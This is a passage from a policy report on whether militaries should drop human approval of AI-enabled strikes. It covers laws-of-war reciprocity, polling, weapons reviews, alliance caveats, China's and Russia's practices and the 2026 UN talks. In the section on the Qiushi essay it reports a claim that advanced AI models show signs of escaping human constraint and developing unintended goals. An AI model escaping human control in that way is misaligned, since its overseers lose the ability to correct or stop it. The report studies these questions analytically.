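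Reciprocity is also more plausible between states, because their governments can retaliate or order restraint. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) examined compliance in twentieth-century wars between states. Each side's conduct tended to follow the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow argued that reciprocity is weaker where individual soldiers can break the rules against their government's wishes, because the enemy cannot easily tell whether the government approved the violation.

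*Covenants without the Sword* (2006), by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, examined wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians than others, even when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, counterinsurgencies and wars for expansive aims. These findings are compatible with Morrow's more favorable conclusion about treaties, because his study also covered many other subjects, including prisoners and chemical weapons. Neither study tested whether the side that complied was more likely to win.

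For autonomous weapons, reciprocity is more likely to sustain limits that the enemy can observe. A government can tell whether its opponent has stopped bombing power stations, but not easily whether an officer approved each shot. A state that keeps an approval step in the hope that its rival will copy it may therefore get nothing in return.

### Public support for military AI

Voters could punish a government for using weapons they find unacceptable. The best current evidence on what they accept comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For this study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

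The table gives the average ratings for three of these uses. The last column, also on a seven-point scale, shows how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| | Finding enemy supply routes | Identifying targets for air strikes | Destroying enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
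| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

China had the highest average across all six uses, at 5.39. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. As the last column shows, Americans agreed strongly that machines should never decide alone to use lethal force, yet on average they rated fully autonomous lethal force as slightly more appropriate than not.

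The wording probably explains part of this. The question described a "defense system" that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, which may have made people think of something like Phalanx. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled objections to matter more if the question described an attack. People may also hold a general principle but make exceptions when they imagine their own soldiers under threat.

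The strongest predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 more points of support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on the use of force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support across the six uses, though it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous use.

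Contrary to what the researchers expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Some may reason that their country cannot leave a dangerous technology to its rivals, which would be a lay version of the speed argument. Others may regard AI as powerful for both good and ill. The survey questioned each person only once and cannot separate these explanations.

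These numbers suggest that a government could field automatic defenses without much public resistance, but they offer much less evidence about whether lawful conduct sustains support for a war. The survey ran from 28 January to 2 March 2026, so it was almost over when a missile hit the school in Minab, and none of the questions described a machine killing civilians by mistake. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these weapons.

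### What legal weapons reviews cost in time

A legal weapons review determines whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully at all. Reviewers consider, for example, whether it can be aimed at a military target and whether its effects would spread uncontrollably to civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires its members to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined the treaty but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

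In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) distinguish this legal review from the senior review under Directive 3000.09 and from the testing that establishes what a system can do. All three draw on much of the same evidence. Wood and Hamilton see the greatest time pressure in the senior review, though they give no figures for how long any of the three takes.

The delay is worst for software that learns from data, because developers have good reason to retrain it as the enemy changes its equipment and tactics. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every four weeks, and testing and review take twelve. By the time troops receive a version, the developer has finished three newer ones. If reviewers then find a serious flaw, the developer may have to correct all of them.

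Wood and Hamilton propose starting the review earlier instead of shortening it. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could consult them as they wished during development. A lawyer might point out in the second week that a drone cannot break off an attack, when adding that ability is still cheap. In the example above, if the company and its advisers gathered nine weeks' worth of evidence during development, only three weeks of review would remain, and troops would be less than one version behind.

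This could give a military better weapons sooner without removing a check, but the time saved depends on how much evidence from one version applies to the next. Wood and Hamilton themselves point out that small changes in training data can alter a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, so tests that last month's version passed may need repeating. Automated tests could quickly check some properties, such as whether a drone stays inside its assigned area, but trials against an opponent who tries to fool it would still take time.

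The advisers would also have limited power, because a company could decline to consult them or ignore their advice. They might also grow reluctant to criticize a design they had helped shape. A military could reduce that risk by leaving final approval to officials who had not worked on the weapon, and by giving those officials the results of the company's failed tests as well as its successful ones.

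## Alliance records: when partners' rules differ

A weapon that passes one country's legal review may fail an ally's, and the United States expects to fight most large wars alongside allies. Allied forces depend on interoperability, the ability to share data and systems and to operate together. A country that drops a constraint may therefore save time in combat but lose help from partners that keep it. How much it loses depends on what those partners contribute and whether they would withhold it.

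### Data, bases and intelligence

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) examines how AI could strain multinational operations. An ally may have the best pictures of a common enemy for training target-recognition software, but governments usually share finished reports that hide how they got the information. AI needs raw files in much larger quantities, and those can reveal what a satellite or listening post can do. Governments also worry about misuse. Turkey, for instance, may have used intelligence meant for the fight against the Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria.

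Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a technique that lets several countries run a calculation on their combined data without revealing the data to each other. This could protect an ally's sources, but it wouldn't help an ally that objects to how its partner uses the results.

An ally's data can give a ship more warning time than the ship would save by dropping an approval step. Suppose dropping the step saves ten seconds, but an ally responds by cutting off data from a radar 200 km closer to the enemy. The ship would lose about 11 minutes of warning against a missile flying at 300 meters per second, and almost 4 minutes against one flying at 900 meters per second. However, few allies would object to automatic missile defense. They are more likely to withhold help from strikes they consider unlawful.

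CNN reported such a case in November 2025. According to its sources, Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed US strikes on them were illegal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false. The alleged dispute was not about AI.

Allies also have leverage through the US bases they host. Lin-Greenberg cites a survey in which 74% of South Koreans and 72% of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of Americans. South Korea and Germany together host more than 60,000 US troops, and he suggests that their governments might forbid the use of such weapons from their territory. Public opinion may be a weaker obstacle than it seems from these figures, since Germans and Americans gave similar ratings to a fully autonomous "defense system" in the nine-country survey of 2026.

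### National caveats and legal liability

A national caveat is a limit that a government places on what its own forces may do in a coalition. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO let its 19 members refuse to carry out or support bombing missions they considered unlawful, according to Corsi and Rogers (2008) in *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance*. In Iraq in 2003, coalition members could show a "red card" to oppose a target, even when they were only supporting the strike. A former Australian military lawyer wrote that the United States generally accepted these decisions.

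Caveats don't always limit a coalition much. If 30 of its 100 strike aircraft belong to members that refuse a tenth of the targets, planners lose only 3% of the possible pairings of aircraft and target, and they can usually send another aircraft. The effect is much greater if the refusing ally has the only refueling aircraft in range or the only nearby runway.

A red card, an ally's veto over a strike, also requires someone to look at the target beforehand. That is easy when planners prepared the target list the night before, but much harder when software suggests a new target every minute or two. Faster targeting can therefore weaken the veto even if no one formally abolishes it.

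Allies have legal reasons to keep a veto. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act is responsible for that help if the act would also be unlawful for the helper. An ally that supplied coordinates for a strike like the one in Minab could argue it did not know the planners had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. That defense would be harder to make if the ally knew its partner routinely ignored such warnings.

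### Less time for allies to agree

Lin-Greenberg's second concern is that AI will leave allied leaders less time to negotiate. NATO has faced this problem before. Until 1978, analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an invasion of Western Europe, which gave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. Soviet-bloc modernization then cut the preparation time to 14 days and the leaders' time to four days.

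NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more exercises. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming ballistic missiles under rules set in advance. Lin-Greenberg recommends a similar approach for fast, AI-enabled operations. He warns that junior commanders might use force in ways governments do not want, and that rivals could try to deceive them with faked orders or intelligence.

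Setting rules in advance lets allied governments keep political control without consulting each other during an attack, but only if they agree on the rules. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three allies on one network. The first requires a person to approve every attack, the second allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and the third treats the same action as self-defense that needs no specific approval. If the network carries out a strike that the first ally's rules forbid, nobody has settled whether responsibility falls on the country that fired, the country whose sensors found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

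Oktenli proposes that each ally state its approval rules in a form that software can read. A shared system would follow the strictest of these rules and record which one it applied. This would protect cautious allies, but no ally could act faster than the most cautious one. During a missile raid, it would probably be better for each country's weapons to follow that country's own rules. But the cautious ally could still be involved in a strike it had not approved if its radar guided another country's missile.

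### NATO's principles and the software its members buy

NATO has shared principles for military AI but no shared rule on when a person must approve an attack. NATO (2022) lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to a rule on human control. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A supervisor with an off switch would probably satisfy this principle, as with the White House's 2026 definition of controllability.

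NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to put the principles into practice. NATO (2023) announced that the board had begun work on a certification standard and planned to finish it by the end of that year. Under NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board*, the people who run NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. NATO bodies must also comply with the certification standard "once issued". Member governments can choose whether to use the board's tools, so an ally can buy a system for its own forces without using them.

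The data-quality framework that NATO (2025) announced in August is more concrete because it sets measures for whether data are accurate, complete and timely, and links them to the AI principles. Measuring timeliness could help planners notice outdated records like the one behind the Minab strike.

It is less clear how NATO has applied the principles to what it buys. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for its operational headquarters, about six months after setting out what it needed. The project's managers should be assessing themselves under the board's procedures, but those procedures don't show what any assessment found. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud business became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for all NATO members, as Tucker (2026) reported in *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*. That approval covers data handling, not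 how software chooses targets.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep following the allies' common principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has since set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy because it prioritizes speed in its competition with China. A European military that can no longer rely on American approval would have to do more of its own testing.

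Allies that approve software separately could end up using different versions. Suppose a developer releases a new model every 90 days. US forces install it after 30 days, as Hegseth wants, while an ally needs 80 days to review it. The two forces would run different versions for 50 days out of every 90, and might get different target lists from the same video. The ally could close the gap by accepting American test results, but only if the United States shared them and the ally trusted the tests.

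Sharing data is awkward for allies even when they have no disputes over principles. Wentling (2026) reported in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* that, according to a NATO official, the 32 members share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

### Fighting beside a country that kept its mines

The closest historical test comes from two treaties that most NATO members joined and the United States did not. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many bomblets. Both forbid members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans, so members had to decide how closely they could work with US forces that still had these weapons.

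Most concluded that they could join an operation as long as they had no involvement with the mines. Human Rights Watch's *The Prohibition on Assistance in the Mine Ban Treaty (Article 1)* (2009) collected their stated policies, and the table gives four examples.

| | What the country ruled out | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Planning for mine use; rules of engagement that let a combined force use mines; mine use by any combined force under Canadian command | Use of mines by other countries for their own national purposes |
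| Norway | Laying mines; strengthening or renewing minefields | Taking cover behind existing minefields |
| United Kingdom | Requesting, guarding or transporting mines; training others to use them | Joint operations in which others use mines |
| Germany | Planning or using mines in a joint operation | US mine stocks on German soil, which it treated as outside its control |

Under these limits, Canadian troops who helped to use mines could face criminal prosecution. US military lawyers warned that the treaty might affect refueling, transport and mission planning with allies. Corsi and Rogers report that the United States drew up guidelines in advance for its special forces to work with British and Australian special forces in Iraq. The United States also had to adjust its stockpiles, and by 2009 it had removed its mines from Italy, Norway and Spain. Germany, Japan, Qatar and the United Kingdom,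 however, had declared that US stocks on their territory were outside their jurisdiction or control.

Alliance ties also led governments to seek looser rules. During negotiations on cluster munitions in 2008, Britain proposed deleting the ban on assistance. Japan proposed limiting it to the development, production and acquisition of the weapons, which would have allowed members to help others use them. Eight countries, including Britain, France and Germany, supported Japan. The final treaty kept the ban, but Article 21 allows joint operations with countries outside the treaty, as Human Rights Watch (2025) notes. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Statement on Interpretive Issues at the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) still urged treaty members to clarify what they could do in joint operations and whether they could host or transport foreign stocks. The United States removed its cluster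 munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom in 2010, but may have kept some in Germany, Italy and Spain, according to Responsible Statecraft.

Allies with different rules have fought together, but the test was fairly easy because they were asking the United States to do without weapons it seldom wanted. Most of the evidence concerns what governments said they would do, and the United States rarely used either weapon alongside these allies. Corsi and Rogers wrote in 2008 that US forces had not used cluster munitions since 2003. Some American officers disliked these weapons, and unexploded American and British bomblets had killed at least five of the two countries' own soldiers in the month after Baghdad fell.

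The United States now appears to want more cluster munitions. In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Corsi and Rogers, whose memorandum argued for the ban on assistance, had also expected the weapons to become less useful.

Allies would find it harder to avoid taking part in AI targeting than in mine warfare. A Canadian officer could leave a meeting when the discussion turned to a minefield. But Maven reportedly supported almost all US strikes on Iran, so an ally that refused to work with its output would have had little part in planning the campaign. An ally could more easily refuse one particular use, such as autonomous attacks in towns, if it could tell which strikes were of that kind.

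### Russia's neighbors leave the treaties

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Lithuania's defense minister had argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use.

Twelve days later, the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice", as quoted in JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). They said the region's security had "fundamentally deteriorated" and the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus was growing, according to Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia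 threat* (2025).

The three Baltic states left the Ottawa Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, says it has "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

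These five exits from the mine ban are the best alliance evidence for the speed argument's third premise, that countries will not keep constraints their rivals reject. An anti-personnel mine is also a simple weapon that kills without anyone approving the individual attack. All five countries joined the ban between 2003 and 2012 and began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Delval and Rogers 2025, *Legality and Reality*). But they left because minefields delay an invader, which gives a small country time to bring up its own forces and wait for allied help, and not because the ban made their own decisions too slow.

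Their allies did little to stop them. UK Defence Journal reported that a British minister, Lord Coaker, acknowledged the countries' "sovereign right" to leave and said Britain's own commitment to the treaty was "unwavering". Britain promised to keep working with them and to limit the damage to disarmament norms. If a country keeps its allies' military support after leaving the treaty, the alliance gives it little reason to stay.

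Human Rights Watch was much more critical, arguing in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the withdrawals put civilians at risk unnecessarily. Its later release, *Landmines* (2026), reported that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can't explain that total, since the first three took effect only in the last days of the year.

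After the exits, 26 of NATO's 32 members still belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The countries that felt most exposed to a Russian invasion left, and they didn't need the rest of the alliance to follow them.

### Who has leverage over whom

Alliances have done more to help members keep their own constraints than to change the strongest member's behavior. In Kosovo and Iraq, allies could refuse individual missions. The United States also moved some of its mines and cluster munitions to satisfy host countries. But this did not lead it to join the treaties banning those weapons, and several allies tried to weaken the cluster-munitions ban so they could keep working with the United States. Withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that a threatening neighbor can loosen a country's constraints more quickly than a permissive ally can.

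A brief news search found no partner that limited cooperation with the United States or Israel in 2026 because of AI targeting. Such a case may exist, since governments often keep intelligence disputes secret. But even Oktenli, who worries about allies' differing rules, wrote in August that the problem was "not yet a live crisis".

Britain moved closer to the United States even after the strike on the Minab school. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe a partnership with Washington on AI and autonomy that Britain announced on 22 September 2026, partly to improve interoperability. They want Britain to require testing and be open about how it uses military AI. They also report that some British policymakers fear dependence on an unreliable ally and worry about a "kill switch".

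The United States can withhold help too, and its partners often have more to lose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the United States decides which NATO allies get access to the AI models most capable of cyberattacks. In October 2026, it suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warnings of ballistic missiles, according to Fix and Fiott (2026) in *Europe’s Defense Dilemma*. Both examples show why a dependent ally might hesitate to start a dispute over targeting rules, though neither is such a dispute.

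That dependence may shrink. US allies are reassessing their intelligence needs and moving toward greater autonomy, according to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026). ICDS urges European governments to develop their own AI industry, including advanced models. European militaries with their own models could insist on stricter rules without risking the loss of their software. But they would have less influence over American systems they no longer bought, and the two sides would have to work harder to make their forces compatible.

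## Whether rival militaries are giving up human control

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. According to the speed argument, governments should loosen their constraints on military AI for a similar reason, since its third premise is that rivals will drop theirs. In the White House memorandum of June 2026, President Trump suggested that this is already happening, writing that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

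Trump named no country and cited no evidence. His phrase could cover anything from a drone that picks its own targets to a camera network that tracks dissidents, and only the drone could make a rival faster in battle. Classified evidence may support his claim. In the same memorandum, he ordered the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, including other countries' AI policies that threaten the United States.

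### What outsiders can observe

The most useful evidence would be a military's orders on who must approve an attack, or its records of who approved past attacks. Outsiders rarely see either, so they rely on less direct evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and official statements | What leaders want from their forces, or want others to believe | Leaders may not enforce the rules they announce |
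| Military journals | What officers and engineers are debating | Writers may know little about secret programs and may censor themselves |
| Procurement notices | What a military wants to buy | A request may never produce a working system |
| Exercises and parades | What equipment exists | Organizers choose what the audience sees |
| Captured hardware | What a weapon could do | Parts don't reveal which settings a crew used |
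| Diplomatic votes | Which rules a government will accept | A government may oppose a treaty for reasons unrelated to its own weapons |

Researchers at CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, warn that high-level plans are poor indicators of what a military develops, and that critics may dismiss official statements as "cheap talk". Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI is one such statement. *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (邵, 周 and 唐, 2026), a commentary published on the Chinese military's news site, explains Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. It discusses AI in general and gives no rule for weapons.

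Evidence is most convincing when several kinds with different weaknesses agree. A request for targeting software, an engineer's article about it and a wrecked drone containing it would together be hard to dismiss. For China, there is no such wreckage to examine because the country has not fought a war in more than four decades.

### What China has promised

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons but defines them very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, it proposed banning weapons that have all of five features:

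- They carry enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Few militaries would want a weapon that meets this definition, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A drone that searches a valley for army trucks and attacks them without approval would escape the ban if its crew could recall it, if it attacked only trucks, or if it didn't learn in flight. China could therefore support this ban and still automate most of its strikes. China put weapons that people can suspend at any time in a separate, acceptable category. That standard is closer to human supervision than to requiring approval before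 an attack.

China has accepted a clearer rule for nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement included no means of checking compliance and did not cover conventional weapons. China also gave up little by agreeing, since few leaders would want a machine to make that decision.

Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence, Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Under this second, narrower standard, a president could approve the start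 of a campaign and then let drones choose thousands of targets.

China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement still counts slightly against the idea that China rejects human control, but one American official's summary is thin evidence of what Xi accepted.

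### What Chinese specialists write and what the army buys

Chinese specialists have expressed serious doubts about military AI in their own journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. Many of their authors worried that untrustworthy systems could attack friendly forces, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. Some wrote that AI could not tell combatants from noncombatants, and others feared losing control of it.

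They also had practical complaints about data. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy said the armed forces seldom digitized the data they kept on paper. Others pointed out that China has little recent combat data, so its engineers have to train software on data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of war. A system trained this way may behave differently in battle.

These writers evidently understand that an unreliable weapon can hurt its own side, but China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), may still drop the approval step. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so the sample can't show how common such doubts are. Only 20 had authors affiliated with the PLA, and most of the rest came from defense engineers and civilian academics. The authors generally favored developing the technology despite the risks, and better software could resolve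 many of their objections. Bresnick also cautions that nobody knows how much influence they have. But criticizing the PLA can damage a Chinese author's career, so doubts may be more common than the articles suggest.

RAND (2026) analyzed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It describes AI as central to "intelligentization", one of Xi's top military priorities, which supports the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the US military by mid-century.

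The PLA's procurement requests also show that it wants to make decisions faster. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to combine sensor data, detect US naval forces and support targeting. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles.

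Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments rather than finished weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but their data excluded classified purchases. The documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. A request for decision-support software also doesn't show how long an officer will have to review its suggestions.

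China's leaders may have reasons other than speed to automate. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the US research institute NBR, suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal ones. But Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, argues that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit its use of decision-support systems.

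A leader who distrusts his officers may want to hand their decisions to machines, but he may also distrust a machine he can't recall. Beijing could take decisions away from junior officers while tightening its own control over when and where weapons operate. Such a force would have fewer approval steps but would still be under human command.

### Swarms and the Qiushi essay

China displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200 drones. If each drone found a target within the same ten minutes, that soldier would have three seconds to review each one. Five reviewers could spend 15 seconds on each, but only if the drones' video reached them through enemy jamming. The swarm's size therefore suggests that some attacks might happen without individual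 approval. However, many of the drones might scout, jam radars or act as decoys rather than attack, and a television report can't show what China's military would allow in war.

Advertising is equally ambiguous. In 2019, US Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. But a military can buy a drone capable of full autonomy and still have a person approve every attack, as with Anduril's Altius.

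CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, a study of Chinese military contracts from 2020, found mixed evidence on whether the PLA was giving up human control. Some PLA officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, but military-affiliated laboratories were researching AI for target recognition and fire control, which such weapons could use. AI and autonomy accounted for about 1.9% of the public contracts, and CSET estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on these technologies, though both figures are now old.

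On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually stark warning, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, under the name Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that militaries were deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems were shortening decision cycles, and that an algorithm's misjudgment could easily escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan added that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraint and might develop unintended goals, perhaps even threatening human survival.

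The last part concerns advanced AI in general, and the essay gave no example of a weapon that had escaped control. Still, an official journal acknowledged that faster decisions can be a danger as well as an advantage. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi's website (求是网) ran the passage again 11 days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

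The essay is weaker evidence of a change in what China's military does. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The essay also didn't call for slowing AI development. 青原 blamed unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive groupings for undermining the trust needed to cooperate on military AI, so the warning was also diplomatic criticism of the United States.

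### What Russian drones and diplomats reveal

Ukraine regularly recovers Russian weapons, which provide better physical evidence than is available for China's. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said a V2U attack drone contained a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small processor common in commercial robots. The agency said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. That month, Ukrainian officials also described a version of the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone, that had a thermal camera and an Nvidia processor.

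The parts show that these drones could run image-recognition software in flight, but not what the software did. The same processor could compare the ground with stored pictures to navigate without satellite signals, follow a target that a pilot had marked, or choose a target on its own. To tell these uses apart, investigators would need to recover and test the software, or show that the drone had no receiver for human approval. Even then, the crew might have been able to switch off target selection before launch. Ukraine also has an interest in publicizing foreign parts, because it wants tighter controls on their sale.

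Russia has also added human control to some of its drones. By late 2025, Ukrainian specialists were finding Shahed-type drones with cameras and radio modems that let distant operators steer them, including toward moving trains. Russia's fiber-optic drones also keep a pilot in control. Russia appears to use whichever drones get through the jamming, whether or not a person is controlling them.

In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators in Kherson province had deliberately attacked civilians, whom they could see on live video. Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving the attack is willing to refuse. If Trump meant that Russia ignores the purpose of oversight, the attacks support his claim. They don't support the speed argument, since the operators made the decisions themselves.

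Russia accepts human control in principle but opposes an international definition of it and wants each state to choose its own methods. Its diplomats have said at UN talks that an operator or a "higher-level control system" should be able to change a weapon's mode or shut it down. That wording could allow one machine to supervise another.

### Confidence in each claim

The table rates how strongly the public evidence supports each of four claims. A "low" rating means that the evidence is weak, not that the claim is false.

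| Claim | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| It is developing technology that could select and attack targets without approval | High | High |
| It has used a weapon that way in combat | Low | Moderate |
| It does so routinely | Low | Low |
| It has decided to give up approval steps to gain speed | Low | Low |

Russia's moderate rating is based on recovered hardware, Ukrainian accounts of what the V2U can do, and the usefulness of such a weapon where jamming cuts the radio link. The rating would rise if someone recovered a V2U whose software ranked targets and attacked the top one. China has not fought a comparable war in which outsiders could find such evidence.

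Trump's claim is therefore more plausible for Russia than for China, and for some Russian drones than for the Russian military as a whole. Even those drones only partly support the speed argument, because their main advantage is that they can operate despite jamming, not that they avoid slow approvals.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating rules.

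Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

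Support was also broad in Geneva. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But a majority can't overrule a single objector, and the US and Russia had already shown resistance at a preparatory meeting, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in September in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. Experts at that meeting eventually adopted a much weaker report than many countries had wanted.

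Russia began the conference by blocking the agenda. Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how delegates repeatedly weakened the text over the following days.

| Time | What the draft would have countries do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either negotiate or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
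| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized an agreement to any "negotiations". Løvold writes that the United States also weakened the text. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but other accounts agree on the main point. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

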